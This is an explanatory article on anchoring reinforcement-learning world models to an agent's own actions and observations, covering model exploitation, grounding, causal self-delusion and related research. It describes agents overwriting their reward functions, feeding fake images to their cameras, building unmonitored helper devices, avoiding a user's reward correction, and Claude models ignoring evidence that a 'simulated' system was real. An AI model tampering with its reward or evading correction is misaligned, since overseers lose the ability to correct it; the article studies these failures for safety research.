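# Anchoring an Agent's Learned World Model to Its Own Actions and Observations

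## Agents, histories and learned world models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and collecting a numerical reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows an action, and use it to try out behaviour without carrying it out. This saves time and wear on machinery, and it matters most where a wrong move could hurt somebody. But a learned model rarely matches the environment perfectly, and an agent that plans with one can find plans that earn high reward in the model but little in reality.

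Anchoring a world model means tying it, and any planning that relies on it, to what the agent has done and seen. The theoretical version, action-observation grounding, restricts the agent's optimisation to policies that use information from its original observation channel and act through its original action channel. In practice, several related engineering methods keep the use of a model close to recorded data.

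Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people apply the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. In reinforcement learning, the term is usually used more narrowly for a learned predictor of the next state or observation, and often of the reward, given an action.

### The loop of action and observation

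Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a reading from a joint. The full condition of the environment at a given moment is its state. The next state depends on the current state and the action, usually with some randomness, and the observation depends on the state:

s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t)  and  o_t ~ p(· | s_t)

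Here s, a and o stand for state, action and observation, t counts the steps, and "~" means "drawn at random from".

The state itself may stay hidden. In the framework of Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, the agent learns about states only through its percepts, which often consist of an observation and a reward. All it has to go on is its history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received so far:

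h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The whole sequence matters because a single observation may not show where an agent is. For example, two corridors in a maze may look exactly alike to a robot's camera. The robot cannot tell from any single image which corridor it is in, but it may be able to tell from a record of two left turns since the entrance.

Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. When every observation reveals the state completely, the POMDP becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), and the current observation can replace the history. Much of the work on learned models assumes this simpler case. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses one letter for the observation, the agent's internal state and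 the state of the world. This is convenient, but it erases the difference between what the sensors detect and the actual state of the world.

Because a history grows with every step, agents usually compress it into a belief state, an internal summary that they use to predict future observations. An exact belief state gives a probability for each possible hidden state, and Zhu describes how to update it in two stages. After an action, the agent applies the transition rule to its old probabilities to forecast the new hidden state. When the observation arrives, it multiplies each state's forecast probability by the chance that the state would produce that observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot gives even odds to corridors A and B and then sees a door. If a door comes into view 80% of the time in A and 20% in B, the probability of A rises from 0.5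 to 0.8. Large neural-network agents rarely do this calculation exactly. They learn a vector of numbers that serves the same purpose, and update it from its previous value, the last action and the new observation.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from the history or, if the state is fully observed, from the current state. It may be deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each action and sample an action from that distribution.

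### Reward, discounting and value

The reward is a number that arrives at each step, and the agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much of it as possible over time. Most formulations give later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward on step k, counted from 1, counts for γ^k times its size. The discounted return of a run is then

G = γr_1 + γ²r_2 + γ³r_3 + …

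With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 on the first step, about 0.35 on the tenth and about 0.005 on the fiftieth. Everitt and Hutter count steps from 1, as here. Many other authors count from 0, which divides every return by γ but doesn't change how policies rank.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent cares about. It equals the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is the discounted value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever. That endless stream is therefore worth as much to the agent as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted rewards of 1. The effective horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a small change in γ near 1 greatly changes how far ahead the agent looks.

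Reward is immediate, whereas value looks to the long run. The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. An agent could estimate it by playing many runs to the end and averaging, but this is slow, and most algorithms use a shortcut. The value of a state must agree with the value of the state that follows:

V(s) = E[ γ ( r + V(s′) ) ]

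where s′ is the next state, r the reward on the way there, and E the average over whatever is random. This is a form of the Bellman equation. Estimating V(s) partly from the current estimate of V(s′) is bootstrapping.

Suppose the maze has a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and γ = 0.9. The cell next to the goal has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The cell before it has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the one before that 0.729. An algorithm that starts with every value at zero and applies the rule repeatedly will spread the goal's reward backwards through the maze, one cell at a time. Errors spread the same way. If the estimate for one cell is too high and nothing corrects it, most of the excess carries over to the cells that lead to it.

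### Fitting a world model

Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function straight from experience. Model-based methods learn a predictor of the environment as well, and they begin with a record of transitions. Each entry holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the state that came next. To fit the model p_θ, whose adjustable parameters are θ, an algorithm searches for the parameters that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

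maximise over θ:  Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a),  summed over the recorded transitions

This is maximum likelihood estimation. A simpler model that outputs a single next state, without probabilities, can instead minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the actual next state. When the state is hidden, the same training method applies to observations, and the model predicts o_{t+1} from the history h_t and the action a_t.

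The sum contains only recorded transitions. A neural network still gives an output for every input, including states and actions missing from the record. For these inputs, the data constrain the prediction only indirectly, through what the network has generalised from other cases.

Many current models encode the history into a compact latent representation and predict how that representation will change, rather than predicting raw observations, so they do not have to model every pixel. Prediction accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether such a model is useful. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant. The model then predicts the next representation perfectly, but the representation is useless for choosing an action.

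If the reward function is unknown, the agent also needs a reward predictor. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) treats the learned reward model as a separate source of error with its own data budget, partly because reward labels typically cost more to collect than transitions. For example, a robot can log its own movements but may need an expert to judge how well it did.

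Agents without an explicit model may still learn one implicitly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. The result does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Their proof assumed a deterministic agent and a fully observed environment, but Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

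### Training on imagined rollouts

An imagined rollout is a sequence of steps that the world model generates in place of the environment. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes a common way of using such rollouts:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores the transitions.
2. An algorithm fits the world model to the stored data.
3. Starting from a real stored state, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the policy picks again, and so on for some number of steps.
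4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these imagined steps.

The algorithm in the last step treats imagined reward, the reward that the model predicts along the rollout, the same way it would treat real reward. Timor and colleagues trace the approach back to Dyna, an architecture published by Richard Sutton in 1990 that mixed real transitions with imagined ones. In the recent systems they study, the policy update itself uses no real interaction.

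An agent can also use a model when choosing an action. It generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In model predictive control, the agent carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes what happens and plans again. Each new plan therefore takes the latest real observation into account, although the choice of action still depends on the model.

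Online and offline learning differ in how often the agent gathers new real-world data during training. An online learner alternates between collecting data and training, so its latest policy produces the next batch of data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop for the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot. The robot drives under its current policy and sends the data to a laptop, which adds them to the earlier data. The engineers then refit the model, train the policy in many parallel simulations on a computing cluster, and load the updated policy onto the robot. After a total of 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

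An offline learner has a fixed dataset and no further interaction, so it cannot test a surprising prediction by trying it. Offline learning suits cases where the data already exist and new trials would be dangerous or expensive, as with medical records or logs of human driving. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from offline experience. Dreamer 4 did better than an earlier offline agent from OpenAI while using a hundredth of the data, and better than agents that only imitated the recorded play.

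### Ensembles and epistemic uncertainty

A single prediction doesn't show how much data supports it. Predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a wheel that sometimes slips, and remains however much data the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) captured aleatoric uncertainty with networks that output a probability distribution, and epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of several such networks.

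An algorithm builds an ensemble by training several networks separately, each from different random parameters and on a different resampling of the dataset, which repeats some transitions and omits others. The networks' predictions should be similar where data are plentiful, but they tend to diverge where data are scarce and constrain them little. The spread of these predictions, called ensemble disagreement, therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

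When each of E networks predicts a quantity with mean μ_e and variance σ_e², the variance of the pooled prediction splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the σ_e² + average of (μ_e − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the mean of the means. The first part estimates the environment's own noise, and the second is the disagreement. Say that three networks predict how far a robot will roll, each with a variance of 0.01. If all three put the mean at 1.0 metre, disagreement is zero. If they put it at 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 metres, disagreement is about 0.43, although each network on its own reports the same small noise as before. Other measures of spread compare whole distributions instead of means.

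Engineers want this number as a stand-in for the model's actual error, which they cannot compute without knowing the true environment. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider it an informative stand-in, assuming the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment.

### A robot, a maze and an untried wall

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses a maze to illustrate the trouble a learned model can cause. One imagined rollout reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. With a few numbers added, this example is small enough to calculate by hand.

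A robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A wall lies between the robot and the goal, and the real route around it takes 7 steps. The robot learns a model offline from a log of earlier runs. The log covers the open corridors well, and the model predicts movement along them correctly. But the robot never drove at this wall in any of those runs, and the model predicts that doing so would take it through to the other side. The model therefore contains a second route of 3 steps. In reality, a robot that tries this route gets stuck at the wall and never receives the reward.

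| Policy | Value in the model | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Go round the wall (7 steps) | 0.9^7 ≈ 0.478 | 0.478 |
| Go through the wall (3 steps) | 0.9^3 = 0.729 | 0 |

A planner that maximises imagined reward will choose the second policy, because its imagined reward is 0.729 and the first policy's is 0.478. In the real environment, however, the first policy earns more. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation as this kind of reversal.

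## What anchoring to actions and observations means

The robot's plan to drive through the wall uses only its ordinary motor commands and camera, so action-observation grounding in the strict sense does not rule it out, even though the plan is bad. Everitt and Hutter introduced the notion to address a different problem, which is that a very capable agent might build a second set of sensors and actuators and use them to feed its original sensors whatever its reward function scores highest. It would then collect full reward while doing something else entirely in the rest of the world.

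Suppose the maze robot's reward function takes the camera image as input and returns 1 whenever the goal appears in it. The robot could hang a picture of the goal in front of that camera and navigate with a second camera that the reward function doesn't use.

### The argument from the search space

Everitt and Hutter's answer turns on what the agent searches over. A planner has to pick from some set of candidates, and in their framework the candidates are the policies

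π : (A × E)* → A

Here A is the set of original actions, E is the set of original percepts (observations and rewards), and the star means "any finite sequence of", so (A × E)* is the set of possible histories. The agent scores a policy by its expected utility:

V(π) = E_ξ[ u(a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 …) | do(π) ]

The symbol ξ stands for the agent's probability distribution over possible environments. The function u gives a number to each complete history, usually the discounted sum of its rewards, and do(π) means that π chooses the actions. The argument then has four steps:

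1. Every candidate chooses original actions, and uses only information that arrived through the original observation channel.
2. A candidate's score depends only on the original actions and percepts that the agent expects it to produce.
3. The agent follows the candidate with the highest score.
4. A plan that observes or acts through a new private channel is not a candidate, so the agent never selects it.

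For example, an agent with two actions, two percepts and two steps can face five histories: the empty one at the start, and the four combinations of action and percept after the first step. A deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each history, so there are 2^5 = 32 policies. The rule "turn left if the second camera shows a door" is not one of them, because no history contains an image from a second camera.

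Anchoring in this sense has little to do with symbol grounding, the problem in philosophy and cognitive science of how a system's symbols come to mean things in the world. A lookup table from histories to actions satisfies Everitt and Hutter's condition, although nothing in it stands for a wall or a door. A system could also have meaningful concepts of walls and doors and still act through a channel its designers never intended.

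### New devices built with old actions

Under this restriction, an agent can still use its original actions to build things. A robot arm can assemble a second robot with its own camera and switch it on, and every movement in that plan is an original action. The agent's world model represents the second robot as part of the environment. The camera's images never enter the agent's history, but the second robot can react to them by itself. Most of a task can therefore be done through a new channel, even though every candidate policy uses only the original actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter mention such helpers while making a different point, that a designer who corrects the main agent's reward function may leave the helpers' reward functions uncorrected.

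Software can give an agent the same opportunity. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which supersedes the 2018 report, mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making particular sequences of moves. The bug is real, but the paper discusses a learning agent using it to set its own score only as a possibility. Such an agent would need only the buttons it started with.

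The restriction does exclude a policy that consults the new channel. The second robot's observations can affect the first robot's choices only if they come back through the original sensors, for instance on a sign that the second robot holds up. The scoring rule also removes any reason to want a private channel for its own sake, because the channel has value only through its effect on the original percepts. That value could still be large if the new device doctors those percepts, so Everitt and Hutter describe grounding as only a partial remedy for observation tampering.

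Whether grounding helps also depends on who assigns the reward. Everitt and Hutter consider a setup in which a human watches the agent and gives it reward by pressing a button. The human judges from their own observations, which are not part of the agent's observations, and Everitt and Hutter conclude that grounding no longer helps.

### Simulation optimisation

Everitt and Hutter combine grounding with simulation optimisation, which leaves the set of candidates alone and changes how the agent scores them. They compare two utility functions:

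u_RL = Σ γ^k r_k

u_SO = Σ γ^k R_t(a_1 o_1 … a_k o_k)

Both sums run over the steps k = 1, 2, 3, …. In u_RL, r_k is the reward signal that arrives at step k, whatever produced it. In u_SO, R_t is the agent's current reward function, at step t. The agent applies R_t to the future history it simulates, even if R_t is replaced during that history.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and honest work earns 0.5 a step, which makes it worth 4.5 under either formula. The agent could instead spend the first step overwriting its reward function with one that always returns 1, and then stand idle. Its present reward function gives 0 for both overwriting and idling. This plan is worth 0 under u_SO but 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 under u_RL, so an agent using u_RL prefers it to working.

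Everitt and Hutter prove the general version. With rewards between 0 and 1, any history in which the signal is always 1 is optimal for u_RL, however the agent brought it about. It is optimal for u_SO only if the current reward function would also award 1 at every step. The drawback of this method is that the agent must be able to predict a future separately from evaluating it, and they know of no way to do that without an explicit world model.

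Everitt and colleagues later renamed the method "current-RF optimization", with RF for reward function, and traced it to a 2007 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. In their grid example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks, and the user corrects it only if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function's settings by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent changes them so that both objects earn reward, and collects both. An agent that uses current-RF optimization and foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour protects its current function even though it is mistaken, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A current-RF agent that ignores this effect when planning lets the user correct the function and gathers diamonds.

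Grounding and simulation optimisation are independent. An agent can judge futures by its current reward function while its search includes private channels, and an agent that searches only over its original channels can still try to maximise the raw reward signal.

### The evolved radio

Everitt and Hutter study ideal Bayesian agents, for which grounding holds by definition. They leave open how to ensure it in a real system, and in a footnote they cite an experiment described in Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

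Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate, without using capacitors. The target was 25,000 swings a second. The circuit was built from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches that could connect them in any combination. An evolutionary algorithm generated switch settings, and a computer set up each candidate in the physical circuit and measured its output. The algorithm then bred new candidates from the best scorers. Oscillation was very unlikely to appear by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

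Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the printed tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during each measurement, which lasted about two thousandths of a second, to earn a good score. In the same line of work, one circuit ran only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was draining to ground through the instrument. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

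This case bears on the first step of Everitt and Hutter's argument. A designer can fix a policy's nominal inputs and outputs and still not know what information the machine that carries it out will use. The algorithm never left its list of candidates, which were all settings of the switches. But it scored circuits by running them, and limiting the switches didn't limit the physical influences that could reach a running circuit. The case doesn't refute the argument, because no part of the system planned anything or followed a policy in Everitt and Hutter's sense.

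Bird and Layzell argue that a novel sensor of this kind could not have evolved in simulation, because the programmer must specify in advance which stimuli can affect which sensors. A planner that tests its candidates only inside a world model is partly protected in the same way, since it can't exploit a radio signal that the model leaves out. The protection is weaker if engineers fitted the model to measurements from real hardware, because those measurements may already include the effects of an uncounted channel.

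### An agent with no clean edge

The idea of an original channel assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to illustrate the problem with this assumption. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material as the rest of it. Bayesian theory describes agents like Alexei, but a real robot is like Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant hold that such embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels.

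One of their reasons is that the world may contain copies of the agent. Two robots with the same program and the same experiences will act alike. Whether the first robot, when reasoning about what to do, should count the second robot's movements among its own actions depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent, and the physics doesn't determine that boundary.

Influences can also get into the agent without passing through its sensors. A knock or a surge of current may alter a robot's program directly. Everitt and Hutter allow for this by letting the policy change from one step to the next:

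π_{t+1} = C(π_t)

where the corruption function C depends on the current state and action. The policy that runs tomorrow may then reflect something that never entered the history, even if the agent chose today's policy from the permitted set.

Theorists have tried to model the agent as part of its environment. They usually start from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simple ones. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct fix, in which the agent predicts its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence under the same rules. The paper proves that, for some sequences of actions, this predictor fails to learn even an environment where each percept repeats the last action.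 The proof uses actions chosen to defeat the predictor, which the agent itself might never take. If the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, it can learn any deterministic computable environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a fuller theory of agents that predict their own actions. Such an agent holds beliefs about whole "universes" that contain it. These beliefs no longer separate the agent from the world, but they keep the interface between them, because the agent still predicts a sequence of actions and percepts. In the most radical proposal that Wyeth and Hutter review, the agent is only some bits in the environment's computation. Action-observation grounding has no meaning there, because there are no action or observation channels to restrict. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions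 is useful.

The paper that replaced the 2018 report, first released in 2019, does not resolve the matter. The report listed grounding among its three tools for keeping an agent aligned with its designer's intentions. In the later paper, Everitt and colleagues instead assume discrete time and well-defined action and observation channels. They also assume that the agent's reward function and predictive model are private, meaning they affect the environment only through the agent's actions.

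### Three senses of anchoring

An agent can be anchored to its experience in three senses. Action-observation grounding limits the agent's search to policies defined over its original action and observation channels. Fitting makes the world model's predictions agree with recorded interaction. Correction updates the agent's belief state with each new observation, so that its beliefs reflect the present. Everitt and colleagues use this third sense in their discussion of belief-based reward, where they rely on observations to keep the agent's beliefs consistent with reality.

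The robot at the wall shows that some of these can hold without the others. Its policies use only the original channels and its model fits the log, yet it still plans to drive through the wall. When it tries, the camera shows that it is still in front of the wall, and the belief state changes accordingly. But the model will keep predicting that the next attempt will succeed unless somebody refits it. For an ideal Bayesian agent, fitting and correction are one operation, because its beliefs range over possible environments and every observation reweights them. Many practical agents update the belief state at each step but the model only during training.

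An agent can fail to correct a false belief even when it receives observations that contradict it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access but were actually connected to the real internet. To varying degrees, the models disregarded or misread the evidence of this connection. Separate instances of one model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same tool outputs without the preceding context. But stronger hints, short of unambiguous proof, barely changed what that model did, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from its beliefs and how much from a willingness to act whether or not the system was real.

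Anchoring also differs from predictive accuracy. An engineer could copy the wall into the robot's model from a floor plan, making the prediction right even though nothing the robot had done or seen supported it. Conversely, a model can match the record exactly but be no guide to what follows actions missing from the record. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, explain this by distinguishing models according to what they represent. Some models predict the observations that would follow any actions, while others predict the joint stream of actions and observations that a particular policy produces in a particular environment.

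In one example, the environment hides a single bit, 0 or 1. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If the reading is right 80% of the time, each reading multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by either 4 or 1/4. An agent that can hold the bit indefinitely can reach odds of 4, 16, 64 and so on, so a model that covers every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

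Suppose a fixed controller chooses the actions and holds the bit once or twice after each reset. At most three readings follow before the next reset, so the odds can take only seven values, from 1/64 to 64. A finite model can therefore predict the interaction exactly. A model learned from the controller's behaviour could predict everything that happens under that controller perfectly and still contain no information about what would happen if the agent held the bit a third time.

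## The agent's own actions as causes

A model of the joint stream of actions and observations has a further weakness if whoever chose the recorded actions knew something that the record leaves out. The model learns to associate certain actions with the hidden fact, which helps it predict the person in the recording but misleads an agent that uses it to choose its own actions. The agent does not know the fact, so its choices carry no information about it. The agent then mistakes its own action for evidence about the world, an error that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls a self-delusion.

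### A prize, a frog and two boxes

In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, and let a be the number of the box the expert opens.

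Somebody who watches the expert open box 1 can use Bayes' rule to infer where the prize is:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) / [P(a=1 | θ=1) P(θ=1) + P(a=1 | θ=2) P(θ=2)]
= (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The observer is right to expect a prize. Suppose an agent has to choose a box using a model fitted to these recordings. The model gives each box a probability of 0.5, so the agent picks at random and chooses box 1. If it enters this choice into the model as though the expert had made it, the model again predicts a prize with certainty, as it would for box 2. Every imagined rollout therefore ends with a prize, but half of the agent's real attempts end with a frog.

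The agent should instead treat its action as an intervention, written do(a=1). This means that something outside the recorded process set the action, so the hidden fact had no influence on it. The agent picks box 1 with the same probability q wherever the prize is, and q cancels:

P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = (q × 0.5) / (q × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.5

The predicted chance of a prize is now 0.5, which is correct.

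The recordings alone are not enough to determine which calculation applies, because the effect of an intervention depends on what causes what. Suppose the recorded person had chosen a box at random, and a host had then put the prize in it. The recordings would look the same, but choosing a box would now cause the prize to be there.

### How a delusion confirms itself

Over many steps, the two treatments lead to different beliefs about the hidden fact:

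as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

An agent that treats its action as an intervention learns only from the action's effects. Conditioning on the action adds the factor P(a | θ) to the update, so the agent also learns from having chosen it.

Ortega and colleagues show the consequences with a five-armed bandit, a row of five slot machines. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an agent imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts the pull as evidence, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other single arm, are multiplied by (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.75) = 2, so losing makes the agent more confident in arm 3. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factor is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.

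Each treatment has three printed runs of twenty rounds. Two of the three agents that conditioned on their actions settled on a wrong arm. One of these two pulled arm 3 nineteen times, won five times and never tried the best arm. The three agents that intervened explored more, and all ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

### Counterfactual teaching and its conditions

An agent with a full causal model can simply leave out the factor P(a | θ). A large sequence model has no such factor to remove, since it learns only to predict the next item from the previous ones. For these models, Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching:

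1. The trainer draws a task at random and tells the expert the hidden fact, but not the agent.
2. The agent assigns a probability to each possible action, samples one and carries it out.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken in that situation. The training algorithm penalises the agent according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
4. The environment responds to the agent's own action, and the algorithm penalises errors in the agent's prediction of that response.

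The agent chose its past actions without knowing the hidden fact, so in this training data those actions give no evidence about the fact, and the model learns not to infer it from them.

The method needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and can comment on any situation the agent reaches, and a network flexible enough to represent the right answer. A fixed set of recordings cannot provide such an expert. Once the agent acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the agent's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different there. Ortega and colleagues left this offline case open and noted that more recordings would not solve it. However, the problem largely disappears when the observations themselves reveal the hidden fact.

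An agent that can practise may not need the expert. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on recordings of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting was the same in every game for ten switches and changed between games for the other five. The experts knew the whole code, so in the recordings the lock always opened after their moves, and the network learned to expect it to open after its own guesses too. The researchers then retrained the network on games it had played itself, with its failures marked. The gap between its predicted chance of success and the true chance, measured as a divergence between the two distributions, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The network was still guessing the five changing switches, but it had mostly stopped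 predicting that its guesses were right.

The failure marks are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text, as though people had written it, will only strengthen the delusion.

### When a model sees less than the policy did

An agent's own history can mislead it in the same way if its model leaves out something that the policy used. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. To save computation, the model leaves out the bear and predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone.

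Suppose the agent has hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. Its average reward for "visit the forest, then hug" is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. But if it commits to hugging before it knows which bear it will meet, its expected reward is only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. If staying at home earns 0.6, an agent that plans with this model will go into the forest, where even the best policy, which looks at the bear first, earns 0.5.

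Rezende and colleagues fix this by giving the model a variable through which everything the policy saw affects the action. In this example, the variable could be the policy's probability of hugging, which is 0.9 on half of the visits and 0.1 on the other half. The model learns the reward for hugging in each case (1 and −0.5), then averages the two, weighted by how often each case occurs, to get the correct 0.25. This works only if the agent sometimes takes each action in each case. A model that takes in everything the policy saw does not need the correction, because conditioning on the action and intervening on it then give the same prediction. That is one reason to fit a model to the agent's full history instead of a summary of it.

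### Tests in language-model agents

Language models learn from text by people who knew things they did not write down. When a model generates text, it also reads its own output as it goes. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". At the next step, its context contains a confident statement that Maxwell is the author, the kind an informed person would write, and the model builds on it.

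Some experiments have found behaviour like that in the bandit runs. According to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its context, even when that action earned little reward. The 27-billion-parameter version mostly did not do this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two peers. They usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Self-delusion could produce these patterns, but so could a habit of copying the context or of sticking with the first option that works.

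In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how models are influenced by their past output by editing it. The models had to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not. The models could see the list throughout, so they had no hidden facts to infer. The experiment shows that a model's own mistakes can lead it to make more, which is a related fault but may have a different cause.

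### When an action really is evidence

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent should sometimes treat its own action as evidence. In their example, two identical copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so it recommends defecting, which yields more whatever that choice is. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's action as evidence of what the other copy will do. Since the copy will do the same as the agent, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so the theory recommends cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues consider this rational for agents that know they resemble each other.

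This argument doesn't justify the deluded agent's reasoning about the boxes. The copies' choices still match when the agent itself is choosing, but the opened box matched the prize only because the expert knew the arrangement. That match disappears when an agent without that knowledge chooses. An evidential reasoner with accurate beliefs about how it makes its own choices would also put the chance of a prize at 0.5. The two theories disagree about real correlations that the agent does not cause, and neither requires the agent to assume that a correlation in someone else's behaviour holds for its own.

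### Learning from other agents and from video

Recordings of other agents may include their actions. The main danger is then that the recorded agent knew something the learner cannot see, as with the boxes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes earlier methods for imitating an expert who sees a context that the learner cannot. These methods require either an expert who responds during training or an interactive simulator. Recordings can also show too little variety in actions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that if the data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit them as well as one that uses it. Some robot world models often predict success for actions that fail.

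Most video has no action labels at all. Latent action models try to infer the actions from the changes between frames. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

1. An inverse model looks at two successive frames and outputs a code for what happened between them.
2. A forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The training algorithm adjusts both models to reduce the prediction error.
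3. A policy learns to predict the code from the current frame.
4. A decoder translates the codes into an actual robot's commands.

Before the last step, the codes are arbitrary labels. Swapping codes 3 and 7 throughout the system would not change how well it predicts the video. Video can therefore teach a robot what a tipping cup looks like, but not which of its own commands would tip one. That link has to come from data with known actions, though a small amount may be enough. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) discusses VPT, a 2022 system that used a little labelled gameplay to train an inverse model, which then labelled a large collection of internet videos.

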